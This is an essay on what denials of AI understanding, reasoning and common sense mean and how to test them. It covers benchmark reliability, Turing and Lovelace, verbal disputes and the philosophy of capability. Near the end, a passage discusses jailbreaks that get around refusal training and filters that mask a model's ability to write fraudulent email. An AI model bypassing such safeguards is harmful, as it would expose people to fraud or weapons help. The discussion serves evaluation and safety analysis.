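# Claims that AI lacks understanding, intentions, reasoning or common sense: what they mean and how to test them

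## A short history of saying what machines cannot do

People were arguing about what machines can do before anyone had built a computer. Much of the argument is now about whether artificial intelligence (AI) has understanding, intentions, reasoning or common sense. In 2026, a denial, meaning a statement that an AI system lacks some ability or mental property, has to account for the fact that AI systems are settling famous open problems in mathematics but still fail some questions that most people find easy.

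The best-known of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found by working with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

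Alpöge guided Claude for months. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), a digest of reactions to the proof, notes that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October took only a single prompt. In August, the mathematician Gowers (2026) doubted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models surpass all people at every part of mathematics. If they did, he reasoned, they work so fast that they would already have produced a great many results.

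The failures on easy questions come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that researchers at Google published four days after Alpöge's announcement. They put 544 elementary questions to 18 models. One question comes with a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required correct answers on every repeated attempt and every closely related version of a question. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved reading an image. These figures do not estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five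 models had got it wrong in four tries.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed the network a stretch of them. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This makes that token more probable in that context. The predictions improve as the process is repeated over a very large amount of text. Developers then usually train the model further, for example on sample answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or on problems whose solutions a program can check.

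Prediction of this kind can amount to doing a task. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He devised a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each "sentence" lists the starting position and then the tiles to move, in order, to solve the puzzle. A model that correctly predicts the next symbol in the solution has picked the next move. Bhatia suggests that if a model could do this for any scrambled grid, one could argue that it had learned to solve the puzzle.

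To write an answer, the software usually draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, those probabilities stay the same. At 0.7, they become roughly 88% and 12%, and close to zero, the software picks the more likely token almost every time. Random drawing is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, so one unlucky draw early on can change the rest of the text.

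### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A system's answers to the same question can vary, so its result depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a system answers a question correctly on 70% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. If the rule requires at least one correct answer in four attempts, the system's chance of passing is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%. If all four must be correct, the chance is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. So it can be true both that the system is able to answer the question and that nobody should rely on it to do so.

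Kelly and colleagues call these two quantities the capability ceiling and the reliability floor, and argue that most benchmarks measure only the ceiling. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) describes the difference as the gap between "usually right" and "always right".

Comparisons with people are also uncertain. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and trick wordings, averages each model's score over five runs. In an earlier version of its results, the best model scored 81.9% and people scored 83.7%. The human score came from nine participants, too few for a difference of less than two points to mean much.

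### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

The most quoted early claim about what a machine cannot do comes from Ada Lovelace, who was writing about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Babbage designed the engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, in the 1830s, but nobody ever finished it. In 1843 Lovelace published a translation of an article about it, with long notes of her own. In the last note she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but had no power to anticipate mathematical truths.

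Her claim is narrower than it sounds in isolation. Earlier in the notes she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, provided that someone knew the series of operations to go through. She expected it to deliver results that no person had yet obtained, but denied that it could come up with the procedure. She thought that only building and using the engine would settle, to everyone's satisfaction, whether it could follow analysis in its whole extent. She also described how people first overrate a new subject and then undervalue it when they find they have done so, a pattern that has recurred since.

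### Turing's game and his list of disabilities

A little over a century later, when a few electronic computers were in operation, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game (*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, 1950). He thought that answering the question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words would reduce it to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part as when a man played it.

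This replacement question can be answered by observation, and Turing offered a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He also saw that success would count in a machine's favour but failure would not show that it cannot think, because a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking and yet do it so differently from a person that it loses.

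Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, later described the essay as propaganda more than philosophy, according to Jack Copeland's introduction to the text. Much of the essay answers objections, and one group of these has the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly, and doing something really new.

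The list mixes tasks with capacities. A task can be specified in advance and then checked. Making a mistake is close to this, and Turing deals with it briefly by pointing out that a machine that repeatedly typed "0 = 1" would be making mistakes. Using words properly is a general capacity that should show across an unlimited range of conversations, so no single success or failure decides whether a speaker has it. The same is true of a sense of humour. Other items fit neither description well. Kindness seems to depend on motives as well as conduct, and enjoying strawberries and cream is an experience. Someone who says machines will never do anything on the list is making many different claims, and evidence against one may have no bearing on another.

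The phrase "do something really new" can describe either a task or a capacity. If it means producing a result that nobody had before, there are examples from mathematics in 2026. If it means originality as a general trait, a critic can accept those results and reply that the new ideas came from the mathematician who guided the model, or from the text that developers trained it on. Turing answered this kind of objection by asking who could be sure that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". His answer holds people and machines to the same standard, but it does not define originality.

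Turing thought that critics usually offered no support for their claims that machines could never do certain things, and he guessed that the claims came from experience with existing machines. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all ugly, built for a narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines in general must be like this. Turing considered this a weak induction from a small, unrepresentative sample, and compared it to English children's belief that everybody speaks English and that learning French is therefore silly. Many of the limits people had noticed were associated with the tiny storage capacity of existing machines, which engineers were already increasing. The weakness of the induction does not show that machines will acquire the missing abilities, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive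 nature" for his own forecast.

Turing answered Lovelace's objection in a similar way. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark described the machines she knew about and did not exclude a later machine that learns. Turing proposed to build one by writing a simple program, comparable to a child's mind, and then educating it. He wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. This describes language models rather well. Lovelace's wording assumes that someone has the machine's procedure in mind. Developers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which a trained model picks its next token, so it is hard to say in what sense the model does only what someone knew how to order.

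Turing also noticed that he made little impression on his critics when he described a method by which a machine could do one of the things on the list, because they felt that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". He took this as a sign that their objections were really about consciousness. If he was right, the objections were not about what machines could do, so no performance could have answered them.

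### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

Later observers saw a similar reaction to machines that worked. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in 2002 that people who come to understand how a system works tend to dismiss it as "just computation". The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in 2004 that once AI researchers solve a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. This pattern is called the "AI effect". Chess is the usual example. For decades people regarded good chess as a mark of intelligence, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics answered that it had won by brute-force search. Reading printed text and recognising speech also came to be seen as ordinary engineering.

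This history can be read as people moving the standard to keep intelligence for themselves, or as people learning something from each success. Chess had seemed to require general intelligence because the only good players anyone knew were people, who had it, and Deep Blue showed that a narrow method was enough. Whether it is fair to revise a test after a machine passes it depends on which of these happened, and the revision alone doesn't show which.

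The opposite error is to credit a simple program with abilities it lacks. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come to the session, ELIZA swapped the pronouns and returned the statement as a question. Nothing in the program represented boyfriends or visits. Even so, many users attributed understanding and motives to it after very short conversations, and Weizenbaum was dismayed by what he called "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to attribute such qualities to a program became known as the ELIZA effect, and it occurs even in people who know how the program works.

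Later accounts complicate Weizenbaum's version. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that some users tried to trick ELIZA and expose it as a mere machine, while many more avoided questions that would have made it talk nonsense. She thought they wanted to keep up the illusion. The two groups used the same program but got very different transcripts because they chose to ask it different things.

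## Why words like "understand" leave disputes unsettled

People can agree on everything a program does and still disagree about whether it understands. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and is right on 83% of the test inputs. The other computes ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air resistance and is right on 76%. A scientist called Dr Benchmark holds that test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and so concludes that the first program understands falling objects better. Dr Decode holds that performance is only indirect evidence, and prefers the second program because its equation captures how distance depends on time. Both scientists accept the test results,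 so repeating the test would not settle their disagreement.

People often complain in such cases that "understand" is vague, conflating five different faults, each of which speakers have to fix in a different way.

### Five faults that pass for vagueness

The word "creative" may be ambiguous, meaning that it has several senses. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who work on AI. They found that 74% of the public strongly denied that AI models can be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may be more willing to count any production of new ideas as creativity, whereas people often think that art, for instance, needs intention and meaning. This is a conjecture, because the ratings don't show which sense respondents had in mind. If it is right, specifying the sense in the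 question should narrow the gap.

A word is vague in the strict sense when it has borderline cases. "Tall" depends only on height, but there is no obvious height at which tallness begins. Trott raises the same problem about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* When the essay was written, OpenAI's GPT-3 was approaching human scores on the false belief task, which tests whether someone can follow what a mistaken person believes. Trott asks whether passing one such task is enough to credit a model with theory of mind or whether it must pass five, and whether "passing" means matching the average person. Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary, but researchers can often avoid choosing one by reporting the score.

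Other words cover several abilities, and a system can be good at some and bad at others. One example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A group of 33 researchers defined it as matching the versatility of a well-educated adult. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, their tests showed models to be strong where knowledge is plentiful and very weak at storing long-term memories. Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 for knowledge and 3 for memory, and another scores 6 for both. They tie if the two abilities count equally. If knowledge counts double, the first system wins by 7 to 6, and if memory counts double, it loses by 5 to 6. Learning more about the two systems would not settle how much each ability should count.

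A claim may also leave unstated which system it is about, what that system is supposed to understand, and how reliably. Chen and colleagues point out that "the system" may mean a general technique, one particular trained model, a trained model with outside help, or the model and its helpers as a unit. If a model solves logic problems only when a person supplies hints at each step, "it understands logic problems" may be true of the model and person together but false of the model alone. Reliability matters too, since the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* did much worse when they had to answer correctly every time.

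Finally, the standard can change over time. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) recounts how numerical calculation was prominent in intelligence tests in the 1930s but lost importance after calculating machines arrived. Standards can also differ between machines and people. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) argued that certain language models cannot think because their accuracy collapsed on complex problems. Wilson (2025) replies in *NLP Meets the World* that people also have limits on the complexity they can handle, yet they are widely agreed to think.

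### Verbal disputes and the method of elimination

Someone who spots one of these faults may conclude that the parties are only arguing about words. The right response to a merely verbal dispute would seem to be to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, so it is worth checking whether the dispute really is verbal. The philosopher David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, explains what makes a dispute verbal and how to test for it.

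In 1907, William James told a story about a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. The people arguing about this in the story agree about how the man and the squirrel move.

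Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from the parties' disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. Many disputes are only partly verbal. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, since two other people could argue over the same sentence because they disagree about the facts. Agreement can also be verbal, as when two critics both say that language models do not understand but mean quite different things by it.

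One side in a verbal dispute can still be right. If both speakers intend to use "go round" as their community does, and the community uses it in only one way, then one of them is mistaken about the language, though not about the squirrel.

Chalmers proposes the method of elimination for testing whether a dispute is verbal. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. This disagreement must be part of the original dispute and must not itself be verbal. If they find such a sentence, they were disagreeing about more than the word. Otherwise, the dispute was wholly verbal, with an exception for very basic concepts. If the new sentence contains another suspect word, they ban that one too. If they have rival definitions, they can replace the word with two labelled versions, such as understand₁ and understand₂, and see whether they disagree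 about either.

Chalmers also gives a rough check for whether the new disagreement is part of the old one. It is if agreeing on whether the new sentence is true would lead reasonable parties to agree about the old sentence too.

### Trying it on "language models do not understand language"

Suppose Ana says language models do not understand language, and Ben says they do. They agree to discuss only how one particular model, working without help, handles written English. Then they ban the word "understand" and near-synonyms such as "comprehend" and "grasp the meaning".

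Some of the remaining disagreement is factual. Ana may predict that the model will fail when someone rewrites a familiar question so that the answer changes, and Ben may predict that it will succeed. They can test this. They may also disagree about how the model arrives at correct answers. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how researchers settled a question of this kind without needing a definition of understanding. They studied BERT, an early language model that had come close to human scores on a test of arguments. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose which statement fitted the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. The researchers discovered that words such as "not"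 helped to predict the correct choice across the test. When they altered the items to remove these cues, BERT did little better than guess.

Other disagreements are about the word. Ana's reason may be that the model has no body. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", a word that people connect with a sensation and that a model trained on text connects only with other words. Ana and Ben agree that the model has never felt a tickle and that it uses the word correctly. If they also agree on everything else of this kind, they disagree only about whether "understand" requires the sensation. They can then say that the model lacks understanding₁, which requires the sensation, and test for understanding₂, which does not.

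They may also disagree about how much risk to accept. Ana and Ben could agree that the model misreads one hospital letter in 2,000 and still disagree about whether a hospital should let it explain letters to patients unsupervised. More testing might give them a more precise estimate of the error rate, but it would not settle that disagreement.

They might have good reason to argue about the word itself, for example when deciding whether a company should tell its customers that its model understands them. Chalmers borrows Charles Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for questions about what words ought to mean. Whether people call an act "torture" affects how they treat it, so it can be worth arguing over what the word should cover. "Understand" matters in a similar way if customers who hear it stop checking the model's answers, and whether they do is another factual question.

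The exception for basic concepts might also apply. If Ana uses "understand" to mean that there is something it is like for the model to read a sentence, she and Ben might find no simpler terms for their disagreement. Chalmers calls such disputes "bedrock" and thinks they include some disputes about consciousness, in which the parties really disagree but cannot say what about without using words for experience. He acknowledges that Daniel Dennett and others reject this, holding that once people have settled what a system can do and how it functions, no real question about its consciousness remains.

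Chalmers's check can also show that a stated reason is not the real one. Trott contrasts two views of whether language models understand. On the "duck test", a model that behaves as if it understands probably does. On "axiomatic rejection", language models cannot understand because they lack something essential, such as a connection between words and the world. If Ana holds the second view, she has to regard any test of understanding that the model passes as a bad test. Being wrong about the rewritten questions would then not change her mind, so her prediction about them was never part of the dispute.

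### The debate of 2022 and what came after

In a 2023 journal article, Mitchell and Krakauer surveyed the debate as it stood around the release of ChatGPT. Until shortly before then, they wrote, AI researchers had generally agreed that their systems did not understand data the way people do. Large language models ended that agreement. Some researchers were impressed by the models' fluent text and by benchmark scores that often matched or exceeded people's. Others replied that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning, because they had no experience or mental model of the world.

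In 2022, 480 researchers in language processing responded to a statement that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of these, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The statement was about what some possible model could do, not about the models of the day, and it left respondents to decide which senses are trivial. A researcher who required bodily experience for understanding and one who required only correct answers could have given opposite replies while expecting the same performance from every future model.

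Mitchell and Krakauer divided the debate into easier questions. Is it a category error to say that systems such as GPT-3 understand? Do these systems form anything like the concepts and causal models that people use? If not, could an enormous set of statistical correlations serve the same purpose? The first question depends largely on what "understanding" means, while the other two are mostly factual. At the time, Mitchell and Krakauer thought these systems lacked the abilities that come with causal models, apart from "limited sparks". They also allowed that machines might have a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

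A later survey found more agreement about criteria than about whether models meet them. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, collected complete answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 80% selected generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence, but only 59% said the models of the time lacked reasoning. This suggests that respondents disagreed about the models, although Højer and colleagues cannot rule out that they meant different things by "reasoning". Another 86 people began the survey but did not finish it, and many stopped just before the questions about what intelligence is.

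About a third of the respondents said that language models lacked understanding. Højer and colleagues see this as a change from the even split of 2022. The comparison is weak, because the earlier survey was about what a model trained only on text could ever do, while the later one was about what existing systems lacked. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the field as "deeply divided" on whether a model understands what it reads and writes.

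### Four verdicts on intelligence

The word "intelligent" causes a similar problem. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) compares four well-known views on AI. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that language models are intelligent, understand language and can have experiences as people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, said in 2024 that AI systems were not even as smart as a house cat, because they could not plan or reason well and did not understand the world. In 2025, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell saw little reason to expect intelligence from language models, which they regarded as oversized systems trained to do well on benchmarks.

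Nguyen interprets Bubeck's group as judging performance, Hinton as judging behaviour, LeCun as judging reasoning, and the Krakauers and Mitchell as judging efficiency. Nguyen thinks the debate would be more precise if each of these facets of intelligence had its own word, and forms the words by adding a subscript to "intelligence", much as Chalmers does.

The subscripts remove only part of the conflict. Anyone who thought the systems of 2024 planned well would still disagree with LeCun, whatever words they both used. Hinton's remark about experiences may lead to a bedrock dispute. As Nguyen notes, Hinton does not appear to define intelligence, so the claim that he was judging behaviour is an interpretation. The verdicts also span more than two years, during which the systems changed a good deal.

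Aguilera Briones more systematically compared how one claim fares across several definitions of AGI, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the answer depended on missing evidence about whether AI was replacing human labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so others need to check the individual verdicts. Even so, the claim's wording leaves a lot open, including which tasks count and under what conditions people and machines attempt them.

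### Does vagueness make a denial empty?

Some people respond to all this by dismissing the question. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) describes claims about machine understanding as "usually either grandiose or empty". The case for "empty" might go like this:

1. "Understand" is a vague word.
2. A sentence with a vague word in it is neither true nor false until someone defines the word.
3. A sentence that is neither true nor false tells nobody anything.
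4. So "language models do not understand language" tells nobody anything.

If this argument worked, it would count just as much against saying that language models do understand.

The first premise is true, although the word has other faults besides vagueness. The second is false, because vague words have clear cases. A man of 2.1 metres is tall, even though nobody can say exactly where tallness begins. Similarly, on almost any account of understanding, ELIZA did not understand the woman who complained about her boyfriend, because it only rearranged her words.

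Philosophers disagree about borderline cases of vague words. Some hold that such a word has a sharp boundary, but that nobody can know where it lies. Others, called supervaluationists, count a sentence as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise, and false if it is false on every one. The sentence "this model does not understand", said of a current language model, may be true on some of these ways and false on others. If so, supervaluationists would say it is neither true nor false as it stands, though many of its more precise versions are one or the other.

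The third premise also fails. Someone who says that a model does not understand contracts is usually warning others to expect certain mistakes, and the warning is useful even if the sentence has no exact truth conditions. A denial is closer to empty when the speaker would stand by it whatever happened and cannot say what would make it false. Trott similarly points out that sceptics who do not state their criteria can always change them later. Precise words do not prevent this, because a speaker can redefine them too.

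Research also doesn't have to wait for a definition. Mathematicians used calculus for more than a century before they had an exact definition of a limit, the concept it rests on. AI also began with a rough concept. The proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name did not define intelligence, according to Nguyen, and early researchers worked on particular abilities such as problem-solving and using language. The drawback was that each research programme had its own standard for judging progress.

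Some people also dismiss the question because they think only results matter. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls them "indifferentists" because they see no need to worry about how a model produced its outputs as long as the outputs are what they want. The paper says the question is far from idle, and the BERT case supports this. BERT's outputs were fine until the researchers changed the questions, and only someone who had looked into how it got its answers could have predicted the failure.

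### When a definition changes the subject

Stipulating a definition can make a vague word precise. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a purpose. He required the new concept to stay close enough to the old one to take over most of its uses, and a definition can be clear but fail this requirement.

*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* stipulates that a machine understands a statement to the degree that it can do five things: check the statement against information it already holds, connect the statement's terms to known things, derive consequences by steps that others can trace, carry out the computations linked to those terms, and report the limits of its own information. Researchers can measure all of these. But a payroll program might do well on statements about salaries, while a person who gets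 a joke at once may be unable to trace the steps. The paper does not claim that a system that passes all five tests is intelligent in any wider sense. Using the tests to refute Ana would change the subject, unless she meant something like them by "understand".

Adding a qualifier to the word makes the substitution easier to notice. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines "systematic understanding", which depends on how well a system's internal model tracks the structure of its subject matter. A reader can accept that a network has systematic understanding and still ask whether that is the kind of understanding in dispute.

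The danger is greater when a definition serves the interests of whoever chose it. Højer and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI had tied a definition of AGI to profits. That definition is far more exact than "as capable as a person", but a company could come closer to meeting it by raising the price of an unchanged model.

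## Denying a task and denying a general capacity

Someone who says that a model "can't count" may mean that it miscounts the mugs in one photograph, or that it has no grasp of number. Showing the model that photograph a few dozen times would settle the first claim. The results would bear on the second only if both sides agreed on how well a system that grasps number should count mugs in photographs. Disputes about AI often go wrong when a critic proves the narrow claim, or a defender refutes it, and then assumes that this settles the broad claim too.

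### What would refute a task denial

A task denial is a claim that a named system can't do a specified task under stated conditions. A complete one also gives a success rate that the system supposedly fails to reach. "This model can't add" leaves out nearly all of these details. A complete version might be "Without a calculator or other software, this model correctly adds two two-digit numbers less than 99% of the time."

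Anyone with access to the model can check this by drawing sums at random and marking the answers. If the first 299 answers are all correct, there is good reason to reject the denial, because a model with a true success rate below 99% would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. A single correct answer would show very little, since a model that is right only half the time could easily give one. A single wrong answer would not prove the denial either, because even a model that is right 99.5% of the time makes mistakes.

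Unless the speaker says how often the model fails, nobody knows what would refute the denial. One correct answer refutes "can't" if it means "never does", but thousands may not if it means "can't do it reliably enough to be worth using". Someone who posts a screenshot of a model failing and someone who replies with one of it succeeding may both be right.

### The extra premise in a capacity denial

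A capacity denial is a denial that a system has a general capacity, such as understanding, that should show itself across many tasks. Nobody can observe a lack of common sense in the way they can observe a wrong sum, so the argument needs a further premise. For example, when some models advised people to walk to a nearby car wash to get their car washed, critics concluded that the models had no common sense. Their reasoning was roughly this:

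1. Whatever has common sense would answer this question correctly.
2. This model answered it wrongly.
3. So this model does not have common sense.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the observation supports only the second premise. The first is false, because people with plenty of common sense sometimes misread a question or answer too quickly. A more plausible version is that anything with common sense would usually get questions like this right if nothing interfered. With that premise, one wrong answer is not enough to establish the conclusion. The critic needs a pattern of wrong answers and some reason to think that nothing other than a lack of common sense caused them.

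People who credit a model with common sense because it answered correctly need a different premise, that anything that answers this question correctly has common sense. A test can support one of these premises without supporting the other. Good drivers nearly always pass a written test on the rules of the road, so failing it suggests that someone can't drive well, but plenty of people who pass can't drive. Writing a fine symphony shows musical ability, but most musical people couldn't write one, so failing to do so doesn't show a lack of ability. BERT's near-human scores on the test of arguments misled people because a system could do well on that test by picking up on words like "not".

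A single result cannot settle whether a system has a capacity, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, but it can still be evidence. Suppose systems with common sense get 5% of a certain kind of question wrong, and systems without it get 60% wrong. A wrong answer to a randomly chosen question of that kind is then 12 times as likely from a system without common sense as from one with it.

But people who look for failures select which answers to report. If they put 100 such questions to a system that has common sense, they have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. If they publish only that answer, readers learn almost nothing about whether the system has common sense. The same is true when a company publishes only the best of a hundred answers.

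### What it is to be able to do something

Both kinds of denial depend on what it means to say that a system "can" do something. Philosophers have long debated what it means to say this of people, and Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply ideas from that debate to AI. Their main example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

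To test whether Kevin can spot forgeries, we need to show him many vases, because he could be right about one by luck. He might also be wrong because the room is dark, which would not mean that he had lost the ability. And he could be right about every vase in a large collection and still lack the ability. He might have seen them all years ago and memorised the labels, or he might be sorting them by how worn they look, when the forgeries in this collection happen to be the worn ones.

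If Kevin is tested only on vases from the Yuan dynasty, we can infer his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. This is an issue of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure.

Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct answer to any question. In one sense it "can" answer any question, since it might, but people who ask what a model can do don't mean "can" in that sense.

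A traditional view, called the conditional analysis, is that people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. In 1956 the philosopher J. L. Austin raised a problem for it with the example of a golfer who misses a very short putt. The golfer tried and failed, but he may be right to insist that he could have holed it. Harding and Sharadin's version of the analysis avoids this problem by requiring only that a model reliably succeeds at a task when it "tries", under some background conditions.

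The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the software that cuts text into tokens. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. They regard this as a convention, and suggest treating something as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across tests.

Because having an ability only requires success under "some background conditions", abilities are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One prompt that works reliably shows that a model has an ability, but to show that the model lacks it, a critic would have to establish that no prompt would work, and nobody can try them all. A critic who has tried ten prompts without success can safely say that the model fails with those ten, which is a task denial. Failures across more varied prompts are better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

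The same phrase can make the account seem too generous. If a model solves a puzzle only when the prompt explains the method step by step, the account still counts it as able to solve the puzzle under those conditions. A critic could fairly answer that the person who wrote the prompt did the hard part. The critic and a defender of the account can both accept that the model solves the puzzle when the prompt explains the method.

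### What it means for a model to "try"

Harding and Sharadin put "try" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have a will or intentions. In their sense, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They judge an explanation by how well it predicts what the model would have produced given a different input.

So changing a detail that matters to the task should change the output, and changing an irrelevant detail should not. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when asked for 24 + 34, and still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34".

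Suppose the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. The answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when the numbers change, so the model is not adding. If the prompt tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, it may output 57 by chance, but it will probably give a different number when the question is reworded.

A model can attempt a task and still fail at it. For example, a model that omits the carry when adding 27 and 34 might answer "51". If its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes, it passes both parts of the test even though its sum is wrong.

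The test can also expose memorised answers. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about which of two things causes the other, evidently because its training data contained them (a problem known as contamination). A high score on that set was therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could work out causes, and new questions would be a better test. Kevin's score is likewise poor evidence if he has seen all the vases before.

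Harding and Sharadin propose measuring an ability by asking a model many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that are not attempts to answer, and checking how often the rest are correct. The result depends heavily on how many outputs the evaluator discards. Suppose a model refuses 90 out of 100 sums and gets the other ten right. It scores 10% if refusals count as failures and 100% if they are discarded. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about a model that attempts only a narrow range of questions.

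A model that never tries raises a deeper difficulty. It never tries and fails, so "if it tries, it succeeds" is trivially true of it. Philosophers have discussed similar cases in people, such as someone with a severe phobia who might easily pick up a spider if she tried, but can't bring herself to try. Many would say she is unable to do it.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits of the two-part test. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the text matters, so there may be no irrelevant details to change. They also accept that no test of outputs can distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. They suggest that "genuine" understanding of meaning, as opposed to sensitivity to which words occur together, may be a case of this kind. Researchers might then have to look at what happens inside the model. A critic who says that a model lacks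 understanding in this sense should not cite its wrong answers as evidence, because the critic's own view allows that a model could answer perfectly and still lack understanding.

### Abilities that do not show

Companies often run a model behind a filter that blocks harmful answers. If the filter never missed, no user would see a fraudulent email, even if the model would write one for anyone who asked. Harding and Sharadin think the model still has the ability in this case, but the combined system of model and filter lacks it. Philosophers say that the filter masks the model's ability, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass without making the glass stronger.

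When developers train the model itself to refuse, it is harder to tell whether it has lost the ability. If a user finds a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around the training, the model still had the ability. If nobody has found one, the ability may be gone, or there may be a jailbreak still to be found. This matters because AI companies also deny that their models have certain abilities. If a company says its model can't help anyone build a weapon, a single success could refute the claim. Harding and Sharadin note that how reliable a model has to be before people should credit it with an ability depends on the ability, and that for harmful ones any success may be a concern.

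Philosophers also distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A pianist on a train has the general ability to play the piano but not the specific ability to play one there and then. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Jian may be able to hit a home run without being able to hit one on the next pitch.

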